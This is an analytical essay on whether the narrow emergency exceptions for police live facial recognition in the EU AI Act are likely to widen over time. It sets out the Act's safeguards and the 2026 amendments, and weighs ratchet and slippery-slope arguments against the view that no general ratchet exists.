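# Do Narrow Emergency Exceptions in AI Law Widen Over Time?

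## What the exceptions permit and what counts as widening

Emergency exceptions in AI law let police or other authorities use an AI system that the same law otherwise bans or restricts, but only for named purposes, usually preventing terrorism, finding victims and catching people suspected of serious crime. The system is usually live facial recognition, in which cameras film people in a public place and software turns each face into a numerical template. The software compares each template with those of people on a watchlist and alerts an officer when two are close enough.

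People disagree about whether emergency exceptions widen over time. Some think powers granted for rare and grave cases spread to common and minor ones. Others see no general rule, since legislatures also repeal powers or let them expire. A third group thinks it depends on how lawmakers designed the exception.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a convenient example because lawmakers wrote out its exceptions and their conditions in detail. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 prohibits a short list of AI practices, and Article 5(1)(h) concerns the police.

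### The ban and its three exceptions

Point (h) prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the full text of Article 3, which defines these terms. Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It is "real-time" when capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. The definition also covers limited short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by briefly holding back footage, but it sets no maximum length for them. A publicly accessible space can be privately owned and can require a ticket.

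A law firm's copy of the official wording, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, has the three purposes for which a country may lift the ban:

- the targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and the search for missing persons;
- the prevention of a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack where the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable;
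- the locating or identifying of a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II to the Act, if national law punishes that offence with a maximum term of at least four years.

The name "emergency exception" fits some of these purposes better than others. An imminent threat to life is what most people would call an emergency. A terrorist threat need only be genuine and foreseeable, so police can act on it well before an attack is close. The search for missing persons requires neither a crime nor a proven danger. The suspect exception covers ordinary criminal investigation and does not require urgency, only a sufficiently serious offence. It applies to a man wanted for an armed robbery six years ago, provided the national penalty is high enough, and it can be used to carry out a sentence as well as to investigate or prosecute.

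The European Commission's *Annex II* page reproduces the annex's sixteen entries: terrorism; murder and grievous bodily injury; rape; kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking; trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, human organs and nuclear materials; sexual exploitation of children; organised or armed robbery; the seizure of aircraft or ships; crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court; sabotage; environmental crime; and participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of the others. The drafters started from the 32 offences in the EU's 2002 decision on the European arrest warrant and left out many of them, including fraud and corruption.

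Recital 33 of the Act describes the permitted situations as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined". The list is exhaustive, but "narrowly defined" is a generous description of the suspect exception, which covers drug trafficking, a good deal of everyday police work. If European police use live facial recognition against drug dealers, that will not show that a terrorism power has widened, because drug trafficking was on the list from the start.

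### The safeguards, in order

The exceptions give the police no power by themselves. Under Article 5(5), a member state must first pass a law authorising the use, which it may do for all, some or none of the purposes. The law must name the purposes and the Annex II offences it covers, and set out how police request an authorisation and who supervises them. The government must send the rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them. National law may be stricter than the Act but not more permissive.

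Where a national law exists, police may use the system only so far as it is strictly necessary for one of the purposes, and only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. This limits whom the police may look for, but the software still has to scan every passer-by to find that person. The police must therefore weigh both the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm if they did not use the system and the consequences of using it for the rights of everyone concerned. They must also keep to limits of time, place and person.

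The police force must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the system may affect and how, and register the system in an EU database. In a justified case of urgency, it may start using the system before registering it, as long as it registers without undue delay. Article 5 does not allow the same delay for the impact assessment, so a force that expects to need the system in a crisis has to do the assessment beforehand.

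Each use also needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. The police must submit a reasoned request, which the judge or authority may grant only if satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate and limited to what is strictly necessary in duration, area and persons. No decision with adverse legal effects on a person may rest solely on the system's output, so the police cannot arrest someone on the basis of an alert alone.

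In a justified situation of urgency, police may start using the system before getting approval, but they must request approval without undue delay, within 24 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so how long an unapproved use lasts depends partly on how fast the authority works under national rules.

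After each use, the police must notify the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority. Both regulators send the Commission annual reports that include the number and results of authorisation decisions, and the Commission publishes its own annual report from the aggregated data. The notifications and reports exclude sensitive operational data.

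### Routes around the ban

These safeguards don't apply to much police facial recognition, because it falls outside the ban. The most important case is retrospective identification, which matches faces in footage that has already been recorded. The Act calls this "post-remote" identification and defines it as any remote identification that is not real-time. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) compares the two regimes.

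Article 26(10), given in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the rules for recorded footage. Police searching for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation in advance, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. A court or an administrative authority can grant it, but an administrative authority's decision must be open to judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision is lawful and can annul it. If the request is refused, the police must stop and delete the personal data. They may never search in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person.

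Unlike the live regime, Article 26(10) has no closed list of offences and no four-year threshold, so a shoplifting case can qualify. Police also need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers the most common reason for running a face search, which is to identify an unknown person filmed committing a crime. Police therefore need approval mainly for later searches, when they already have a suspect and want to trace that person's movements. They must still record each use in the case file and report annually.

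Article 2(3) provides a second route by excluding AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. It also leaves the competences of member states in this field untouched. A police unit with intelligence duties could therefore in principle rely on the exclusion. But a system that both an intelligence service and detectives use does not qualify, because it is not used exclusively for national security. Terrorism is both a police matter and a national security matter, so whether the exclusion applies depends largely on how a government labels an operation, and outsiders can rarely check the label.

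The Act's police biometric rules rest on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the treaty's data protection clause, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. Protocols to the EU treaties give Ireland and Denmark special positions on police and criminal justice measures of that kind. According to the European Commission's *Recital 41* page, Article 5(1)(h), Article 5(2) to (6) and Article 26(10) do not bind Denmark in police and criminal justice cooperation. According to the Commission's *Recital 40* page, Ireland is exempt from the same provisions only where it is also outside the underlying EU cooperation rules. The Irish protocol lets the government opt into such measures case by case, as the law firm William Fry notes in *Ireland's AI Act Exemptions*. In both countries, national law may therefore be the only limit on police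 use of biometric systems.

The Act also doesn't change the rules on identity checks. If a person refuses or is unable to give a name when stopped, officers may run that person's face through a database without the authorisation that Article 5 requires, provided other law allows it.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation that amends the AI Act and postpones parts of it. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus did not change the three exceptions, the safeguards in Article 5(2) to (7), Annex II or the national security exclusion. It added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without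 their consent, and the other covers those that produce child sexual abuse material.

The ban on child abuse material came with an exception for cases where national law recognises a defence of acting with a legal right. The preamble gives the example of authorities that generate such material to investigate crime. Because the ban and its exception are both new, this does not count as widening an existing exception.

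The dates did move for retrospective identification:

| Rule | Original date of application | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live identification, its exceptions and safeguards | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of the ban | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Article 26(10), retrospective identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

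Police forces whose retrospective systems are already in service when the rules start have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until then, the authorisation rule in Article 26(10) does not bind them, but Directive 2016/680, the EU's general data protection law for police, still governs their use of biometric data.

Article 5(2) has made the impact assessment a condition of live use since February 2025, but Article 27, which sets out what the assessment must contain, has been delayed and will not apply to these systems until the end of 2027. The Omnibus also lightened the assessment slightly by letting police refer to their existing data protection assessment or copy parts of it. These changes add no purpose or offence to an exception, but they make the looser of the two regimes less strict for longer.

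The European Commission must review the Article 5 list of bans every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found that most member states consulted saw no need for change, largely because they had so little experience of the bans. The review assesses whether a harmful practice is missing from the list and whether other EU law already deals with it, but not how police have used the exceptions.

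### Three kinds of widening

An exception can widen in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. A hypothetical country's law might allow live facial recognition to find missing persons and to locate people suspected of murder or drug trafficking.

An exception's text widens when a legislature adds purposes, offences, places, users or time to it. For example, after a run of burglaries, the imaginary parliament votes to add burglary to the list of offences. Anyone can see the change by comparing the two versions of the statute.

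Widening by interpretation happens when officials or courts read the same words to cover more. For example, the police legal department in the same country issues a memo stating that "missing persons" includes asylum seekers who have left their assigned accommodation, and a court accepts that reading. Evidence of this kind of widening appears in rulings, guidance and internal memos, some of them secret.

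Widening in use happens when police use the power more often, or for lesser offences, while the wording of the law stays the same. In its first year the imaginary police force deploys the system four times, always to find murder suspects. In the sixth year it deploys it 300 times, mostly to find street dealers. Every deployment is lawful. Only published figures that give the offences as well as the number of deployments would reveal this change. The authorisation counts in the EU's annual reports can show more frequent use, but they will show a shift to lesser offences only if the Commission's template asks for offences too.

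The exception can widen without any change to the AI Act's text, so a count of amendments would miss some of the growth. Annex II is a closed list that only the legislature can lengthen. The Commission may amend several of the Act's other annexes by itself, but not Article 5 or Annex II. National laws can still widen the exception in two ways. A country whose first law covers only missing persons may add all the Annex II offences later. A national parliament may also raise the maximum penalty for some form of environmental crime from three years to five, which takes the offence past the four-year threshold even if nobody in the debate mentions facial recognition.

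Function creep is the use of a system or dataset for purposes other than the one it was built for. It is related to widening, but it concerns the technology rather than the legal clause, and one can occur without the other. If police load a watchlist with photographs that a passport office collected for travel documents, the photographs serve a new purpose, but the exception may be no wider than before.

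A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Article 5 has no sunset clause for its exceptions, so nothing forces EU lawmakers to vote on them again. The Commission must review the list every year, but the exceptions continue if it does nothing. A related claim, the ratchet, is that powers grow in a crisis and do not return to their former level afterwards. This is a stronger claim than that exceptions widen, because exceptions that widen could later shrink back.

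None of these definitions implies that widening is an abuse. A parliament that adds an offence to an exception after open debate has widened it in the full sense, and may have been right to do so.

### What "tend to" requires

The claim that exceptions tend to widen is about a proportion, so testing it requires counting the exceptions that did not widen as well as those that did. Suppose a researcher finds ten surveillance powers that were introduced to fight terrorism and later used against petty crime. If only twelve powers were ever introduced to fight terrorism, the tendency to widen is very strong. If a hundred were, the ten cases show that widening can happen but are little evidence that it is likely.

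Exceptions that did not widen are harder to find because they make dull news. A newspaper reports that police have begun using a counter-terrorism power against fly-tippers, but it seldom reports that a power stayed the same for another year, or that officials let one expire because nobody had used it. A fair count therefore has to look for exceptions that stayed narrow, that lapsed, that a legislature repealed or cut back, and that police never used.

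Any measure of widening also has to allow for time. The exceptions in Article 5 have applied for less than two years, so their unchanged wording is weak evidence that they will stay unchanged for twenty. One way to treat old and new clauses alike is to count widenings per year in force. If twenty exceptions have been in force for a combined 150 years and legislatures have widened them six times, the rate is one widening for every 25 years in force. A two-year-old clause that has not been widened then adds two years to the total, without being counted as permanently narrow.

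The rate of widening will differ between the text of an exception and its use. Changes in the text are easy to check, while changes in use are often impossible to check, so a count based only on statutes will tend to understate widening and one based on scandals will overstate it.

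## The view that exceptions widen

People who expect emergency exceptions to widen mostly base their view on causes rather than on counts of past cases. They argue that certain pressures make it easier to pass a wide exception than to keep a narrow one. An economic historian, several legal scholars and a number of campaign groups have each described some of these pressures, and their accounts overlap but don't form a single theory.

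### The ratchet

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, wrote *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) to explain why the US federal government of the 1980s was, on the usual measures, three to six times as large as in 1900. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, the think tank where Higgs is a senior fellow, he found that much of the growth came in spurts during wars and depressions. Spending and controls often fell back after a crisis, but each crisis left institutions and attitudes that became a new baseline for growth, a pattern Higgs calls the ratchet effect.

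In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that other economists test his idea on spending figures and miss changes in the scope and power of government, which are hard to measure. One of his examples is the Americans who worked in the War Department and similar bodies during the Second World War. They returned to their law offices and classrooms with new contacts and a taste for power, and some ran American foreign policy for decades.

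Higgs limits the thesis by arguing that a crisis makes government grow only where the prevailing ideology favours growth. In the depression of the 1890s unemployment reached 18 percent, yet President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left it to local government and charity.

Higgs's evidence bears only indirectly on police exceptions. He studied a whole government, mostly its economic side, and a government can keep growing while a particular police power lapses. A ratchet also requires only that a power not shrink back, so an exception that kept its original wording and use for fifty years after the crisis would fit the ratchet without having widened. Higgs reasonably rejects critics who expect a flawless law of history, but legal scholars such as Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule deny that any general ratchet exists.

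### How emergency law becomes ordinary law

The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) argues in *Chaos and Rules* that people tolerate harsh emergency measures because they assume they can keep those measures separate from normal law by confining them to a period, a place or a group of enemies. In his view, these barriers usually fail.

One of Gross's main examples is the right to silence in the United Kingdom. On 20 August 1988 a bomb in Northern Ireland killed eight British soldiers. Five days later the government decided, as part of a package of security measures, to limit suspects' right to stay silent under police questioning and at trial. Ministers defended the limits as a measure against terrorists trained to say nothing, but the order that Parliament approved did not mention terrorism and applied to every suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament copied its provisions almost word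 for word into a law for England, and the Home Secretary cited the order as his model. The main opposition party abstained. Gross thinks that people who had accepted the limits for Northern Ireland were in a weak position to resist them at home.

The power was extended to a new place in 1994, which is a widening in the text. The text did not widen from terrorists to all suspects, because the 1988 order covered all suspects from the start and only the speeches were about terrorism. Anyone using the case as evidence of widening has to compare the clauses, since politicians often describe a broad clause by its most alarming use.

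Gross also reports the scholar Walsh's five-stage account of Ireland. First, the legislature passes an emergency law against terrorists. Second, the police stretch the law, but still only in terrorism cases. Third, the public, lawyers and judges accept the stretched version. Fourth, the police use the powers against ordinary criminals. Fifth, the legislature writes the powers into the ordinary criminal code. In this account, the powers widen through use and interpretation before the legislature amends the law.

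Gross concludes that some prohibitions should stay absolute, with no emergency exception. An official who believed that a catastrophe left no choice would break the law openly, and the public would then decide whether to punish or ratify the act. For live facial recognition, this would mean a ban without exceptions, and a police chief who used the system to find a kidnapped child would have to answer for it afterwards. The proposal is attractive only to someone confident that written exceptions spread, because otherwise it gives up a judge's prior approval for little in return.

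### Equipment that the police already own

Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes others materially more likely to later make a decision you oppose. The two decisions need not be logically connected, and a clear line between them does not prevent the second if other voters prefer to draw the line further on.

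His example is street cameras and face recognition. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 percent want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30 percent of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the price. A proposal for cameras with face recognition then gets 42 percent and fails, while one for plain cameras gets 56 percent and passes. A few years later the cameras are paid for, so the price objection is gone, and 60 percent vote to add face recognition. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

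Volokh made up the numbers in his example, and the slide from plain cameras to face recognition depends on them. If 30 percent of voters want no cameras, 40 percent want plain ones and 30 percent want face recognition, and price doesn't affect their votes, the middle group can vote for cameras and then join the opponents of cameras to block face recognition.

The costs of live facial recognition follow the same pattern. Once a police force has bought the vans and software and trained its officers, it can search for another category of suspect by adding names to a watchlist. If these costs explain why exceptions widen, places that have bought equipment should extend their exceptions sooner than places that have only passed the law, and deployments should rise fastest soon after a purchase.

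Function creep also belongs here because it begins with an existing system. Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in what a data system properly does that is both transformative and hard to perceive. The extensions look like more of the same, but at some point the system becomes a different kind of thing. An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects that definitions like this treat creep as an aberration, when the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. Koops also points out that the term is pejorative. People use it when they think a change needs debating, but that doesn't establish that the change was bad.

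### The fear of blame

A minister who refuses a power that might have stopped an attack may face an inquiry and lose office, while one who grants a power that proves unnecessary usually faces no consequences, because the harm is spread thinly across many people and much of it is invisible. So even a politician who doubts that a power works has a reason to vote for it, and a stronger reason not to be the one who repeals it. Gross opens his article with a warning from the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman that this can become a cycle, in which each successful attack leads to repressive laws and the next attack leads to demands for harsher ones.

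If blame matters this much, extensions should cluster in the weeks after attacks, opposition parties should abstain more often than they vote against, and unused powers should survive. The British events of 1988 and 1994 fit the first two expectations. But in Sweden, after the prime minister, Olof Palme, was murdered in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending a narrow surveillance power from foreigners awaiting deportation to Swedish citizens, and refused. Politicians can evidently withstand this pressure, as Cleveland did, at least when the legal culture supports them.

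### Each extension as the next baseline

Gross compares emergency powers to a drug whose dose has to rise to give the same relief. In the first crisis the government judges new powers against ordinary law, but in the next it judges them against the powers it used last time, so measures that once seemed extreme look moderate.

The philosophical overview *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives a good illustration that goes back to Nelson Goodman. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers grew worse, yet experts kept accepting them because they compared each new one with a set of "Vermeers" that already included his earlier forgeries. When someone took all the forgeries out of the set, the latest ones looked awful.

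Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces how surveillance powers widened through legislation in Sweden. A 1973 law let the police tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport, usually between zero and three people a year. In 1989 a committee called it "hardly thinkable" to allow surveillance on such vague grounds against serious crime in general. In 2007 parliament gave the security service a wider power to use preventive surveillance against terrorism and other national security crimes, and the government cited the 1973 law as proof that such surveillance was not new. A 2012 law allowed access to historical phone and internet records, including the location of phones, to prevent or detect any crime that can carry two years in prison.

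If baselines shift in this way, each bill's official justification should cite the previous extension and contain little about the original law. Naarttijärvi found this pattern in the Swedish preparatory papers. But the barrier of 1973 lasted 34 years, and it fell after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London, when most Western states were passing similar laws. The old act gave the government a convenient argument in 2007, but it is much less certain that parliament would have refused the new power without it.

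Campaigners often describe the process as deliberate. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net denounces a "strategy of small steps", in which France introduced camera-analysis software as a temporary experiment and then kept extending it. Some advocates do plan in steps. Volokh quotes Pete Shields, the founder of an American gun control group, who said openly in 1976 that registering handguns was a step toward banning most of them. But small steps can also add up without a plan. Volokh notes that busy people sensibly ignore small changes, so a series of them can pass when the same changes would have failed if proposed together.

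### "If for terrorism, why not for murder?"

Once the law makes an exception for one grave crime, people can ask why victims of another deserve less. Volokh calls this an equality slippery slope and gives the example of school vouchers. Some voters would prefer no vouchers for private schools, but once the state pays for secular private schools, they think it unfair to exclude religious ones, so they vote to include them.

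The EU's AI Act already lists murder, so in Europe the argument for widening starts with lesser crimes. Annex II covers organised or armed robbery, and somebody will ask why the police may scan a crowd for a robber who used a knife but not for one who used his fists. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of his article published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh adds that lawmakers and courts may also drop a fine distinction simply because it is complicated to apply.

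A law can also change opinions. People tend to assume that an existing law has a sound reason behind it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, and then accept further proposals that rest on the same reason. *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports an experiment by Corner and colleagues in which participants decided whether a region deserved the status of an area of outstanding natural beauty, based on how many species of wild animal lived there. The researchers then told those who had said no that a region with a similar number had received the status, and a significant number changed their answer. The experiment supports the idea that classifying one case makes people more likely to classify similar cases the same way, though judging a region by its species count is much simpler than deciding which crimes justify scanning a crowd.

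If arguments from fairness widen an exception, new offences should closely resemble those already on the list, the minimum penalty should fall, and supporters should talk more about consistency than about evidence that the power works.

### Agencies that ask for more

Police forces and security services use the powers, want to keep them and know the most about them. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, says that opportunists inside and outside government create the ratchet by using emergency measures to pursue their own aims. Hanke and Higgs (2001), in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, report that the US Department of the Interior asked for a bigger budget during the Second World War, saying it was doing "essential war work".

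Emergency powers can also widen in use as officials get used to their convenience, and Israel is a clear case. Its governments have been able to issue emergency regulations since 1948, and for about 25 years they did so sparingly, mainly for security. After the 1973 war they began using them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. Gross cites a study of the back-to-work orders, which found that officials had often issued them when nothing was urgent because an order was easier than negotiating.

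Agencies can also argue that the limits on a power stop it from working. Naarttijärvi calls the resulting cuts to these limits "safeguard rollbacks". The Swedish law of 2007 required particular reasons to think that a specific person would commit a specific serious crime. A later evaluation found that the security service could rarely meet this standard, and parliament lowered it in 2015. In 2013 the security service and the national police gained the right to direct signals intelligence, on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. Parliament removed this condition in 2019 after the government called it impractical. It instead barred the two agencies from using the intelligence in criminal investigations. The stated purposes of these powers hardly changed, so comparing lists of purposes would not reveal either rollback.

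Secrecy helps agencies argue for wider powers. The agency asking for a wider power often holds the only detailed evidence of what the old one achieved, and legislators can't easily test a claim that a safeguard led to deaths. The AI Act's published reports will leave out sensitive operational data, so the same difficulty will arise with facial recognition. If agencies drive widening, their requests would follow reviews that rely on unpublished cases, and safeguards would weaken before the permitted purposes expand. An agency may be right that a rule is unworkable, but outsiders will often be unable to tell.

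### How small chances add up

Even a modest chance that any one parliament will widen an exception adds up to a large chance over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each newly elected parliament has a 20 percent chance of widening a certain exception, whatever earlier parliaments did. The chance that five in a row leave it alone is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one widens it is about 67 percent. Over ten parliaments, that chance rises to about 89 percent.

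This calculation supports the view less strongly than it seems to, because it leaves out the chance that a parliament narrows the exception. Suppose each parliament also has a 5 percent chance of narrowing it, and every change is one step of equal size. The average drift toward a wider exception is then 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 steps per parliament, or 0.75 steps over five parliaments. If narrowing were as likely as widening, the average drift would be zero.

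| Chance of widening, per parliament | Chance of narrowing, per parliament | At least one widening in five parliaments | Wider after five than at the start | Same width | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 67% | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 36% | 28% | 36% |

The chance of at least one widening is 67 percent in every row, including the one with no drift. Finding that two thirds of exceptions had widened at some point would therefore not show that exceptions tend to end up wider. That depends on how often legislatures widen exceptions compared with how often they narrow or repeal them.

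The table also leaves out the central claim of Gross and Volokh, that one widening makes the next more likely. Suppose the chance of widening in each parliament rises from 20 to 40 percent after the first widening, with no narrowing. The chance of at least one widening in five parliaments is still 67 percent, but the expected number of widenings rises from 1 to about 1.3. If second widenings came sooner after the first than the first came after enactment, that would suggest that one widening leads to another, rather than that amendments arrive at a steady rate. Even that could mislead, since some exceptions may be more popular than others and attract every kind of extension.

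### What a slope needs at each step

Mario Rizzo and Douglas Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, say that one step makes the next more likely, not inevitable. If widening an exception from terrorism to shoplifting takes four extensions, and each has a 70 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching shoplifting is 24 percent. Someone who predicts that outcome needs a reason for every step. The price of cameras may explain why a police force that owns them looks for more suspects, but it doesn't explain why a parliament would lower the penalty threshold.

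A blurred boundary is not by itself a reason to expect an exception to widen. *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives the example of speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as 30, but the arbitrary line does no harm. The overview also reports a sharper objection from the philosopher den Hartogh, who asks why we should expect to lose the ability to tell scanning for terrorists from scanning for shoplifters if we have it today. Volokh reasonably answers that different people, with different preferences, will draw the line later. His prediction is therefore about votes rather than moral decline, which makes it easier to check.

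Volokh says he would have liked to use case studies, but that it is generally very difficult to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway. He also acknowledges that a first step can backfire by energising its opponents.

A later extension may also be a good decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts that in 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines, said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Opponents could fairly say they had been right about the slope, while supporters saw the ban as a bold step to protect the town's citizens.

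Whether an extension is a slide or a sound decision depends on why it passed. A parliament may add an offence because trials showed that the system finds such suspects with few false alerts, which would have justified a wider clause at the start. But it may also add the offence because the vans are already paid for, or because the last extension went through without trouble, and neither reason bears on whether the police should have the power.

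## The view that there is no general ratchet

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, accept that governments take on more power in emergencies, but they deny that any general mechanism stops this power from shrinking once the danger has passed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American lawyers argued over how far judges should defer to the president in a crisis. Critics of deference argued that emergency powers outlast the emergency and that frightened people choose bad policies. Posner and Vermeule rejected both arguments in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and again in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007).

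### What would stop a power from falling?

Posner and Vermeule's main objection to the ratchet theory is that it lacks a mechanism that would prevent legislatures from reversing emergency measures. A legislature that passes a surveillance power one year can repeal it a few years later by the same procedure. If it doesn't, the theory needs a further explanation, because the original emergency explains only the first vote.

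They also think the theory implausibly assumes that the people who consent to emergency powers fail each time to foresee that the powers will last. If such powers reliably outlasted emergencies, voters would have noticed after the third or fourth crisis, and those who dislike permanent powers would then refuse them or demand an expiry date.

Posner and Vermeule's third objection is that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than a series of emergencies does. They add that ratchet theorists overlook trends in the opposite direction, such as the growth of individual rights. They also reject an optimistic version of the ratchet, in which each crisis leaves people freer than before. If technology is the cause, police powers should grow about as fast in quiet years as after attacks. Higgs found that much of the growth of American government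 came in spurts, which counts against their explanation, at least for the size of government.

Posner and Vermeule's demand for a mechanism that keeps emergency powers from being withdrawn is fair, but ministers' fear of blame and the money already spent on equipment could each be one, since both make repeal harder than enactment. Their objection is therefore stronger against a universal ratchet than against the narrower claim that powers backed by equipment and an agency are hard to remove.

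According to the Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*, a favourable review of the 2007 book, courts and Congress reassert themselves as an emergency fades. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills after the Korean War had stabilised, and within five years of the 2001 attacks courts began to strike down some of the government's detention practices. The reviewer also quotes Abraham Lincoln, who could not believe that Americans would lose their peacetime liberties because of military arrests during the Civil War. Lincoln compared the idea to a man acquiring such a taste for emetics during an illness that he kept taking them for life. But the reviewer's claim that restrictions have never outlasted emergencies is wrong, because the Espionage Act of 1917 is still in force.

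### What happened after America's wars

The law professor Geoffrey Stone tested the idea of a ratchet against American history in *Perilous Times* (2004), a book on free speech in wartime from 1798 to the war on terrorism. He disagrees with Posner and Vermeule about much else, since he thinks fear has repeatedly driven Americans to overreact. But in *War Fever* (2004), an article adapted from the book, he denies that lost rights never return. He writes that after each episode the commitment to civil liberties "rebounded, usually rather quickly, sometimes more robustly than before".

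His earliest case fits this best. In 1798, during an undeclared war with France, Congress passed the Sedition Act, which banned criticism meant to bring the government, Congress or the president into contempt. Stone (2003), in *Civil Liberties in Wartime*, a speech reprinted in the Congressional Record, recounts that the Federalist government prosecuted every newspaper of the rival Republican party and none of its own supporters. The act expired on the last day of President John Adams's term, so his Republican successor, Thomas Jefferson, never had the chance to use it against the Federalists. Jefferson pardoned everyone convicted under the act, and forty years later Congress repaid the fines.

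The First World War is a more mixed case. Prosecutors and judges soon widened the Espionage Act of 1917 by interpretation, treating it as a ban on seditious speech although it was not aimed at dissent in general. Congress then widened the text with the Sedition Act of 1918, which prohibited disloyal or abusive language about the government, the Constitution, the flag or the armed forces. The government prosecuted more than 2,000 opponents of the war or the draft, and judges often imposed sentences of 10 to 20 years. But Congress repealed the 1918 act in December 1920. By 1923 the government had released everyone convicted under the two acts, and over the next half-century the Supreme Court overruled all its decisions upholding the convictions.

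The Espionage Act of 1917 survived. Stone's *Free Speech and World War II* recounts that Congress re-enacted it after France fell to Germany in 1940, so that its provisions applied in peacetime for the first time. The episode counts against a ratchet if one follows the 1918 act, which was repealed within three years, but for one if one follows the 1917 act, which was extended to peacetime twenty years after the war that produced it.

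Stone thinks officials learned from this. Days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the authorities arrested several men in Los Angeles for allegedly praising Hitler and charged them under the Espionage Act. Attorney General Francis Biddle, who was determined not to repeat the mistakes of the previous war, had the charges dismissed at once. But President Roosevelt kept asking when Biddle would indict the "seditionists", and arrests of other opponents of the war began the following summer.

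The Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government, followed a similar course. Prosecutors used it only twice during the war, largely because three successive attorneys general opposed it. Someone counting in 1945 could have listed it as a barely used power. The government then used it against the leaders of the American Communist Party, and in 1951 the Supreme Court upheld their convictions, a position it abandoned in 1969.

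The case closest to police surveillance came during the Vietnam War, when the FBI compiled political dossiers on more than half a million Americans. Congressional committees condemned the programme once it became public, and in 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines restricting the FBI's political surveillance. In 2003, Stone said that the government had "eviscerated" long-standing Justice Department restrictions of this kind since the 2001 attacks. The retreat from political surveillance lasted about 25 years, but the guidelines were the department's own rules, so officials could loosen them without going to Congress.

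Stone qualifies his optimism. He says the rebound was not inevitable and is reassuring only if wars are reasonably short, which a campaign against terrorism may not be. He believes the great restrictions of the past are "less thinkable" now but admits that nobody knows what the country would have done after six attacks on the scale of September 11 in a single month. The Wilson Center's *Perilous Times*, an account of a talk he gave on the book, reports that the pattern of later regret had not guided subsequent wartime presidents.

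### The powers that people forget

Lists of emergency powers that outlived their emergencies have a survivorship bias. People compile them by looking at the laws now in force and asking which ones began in a crisis, so they miss powers that ended decades ago.

This bias can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliament passes one emergency power a year. Nine in ten last two years, and the tenth lasts forty. In the long run, an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 short-lived powers and 0.1 × 40 = 4 long-lived ones are in force on any day. So about 69 percent of the powers in force are long-lived, compared with 10 percent of those passed. A researcher who examined every power in force, however carefully, would wrongly conclude that most emergency powers persist.

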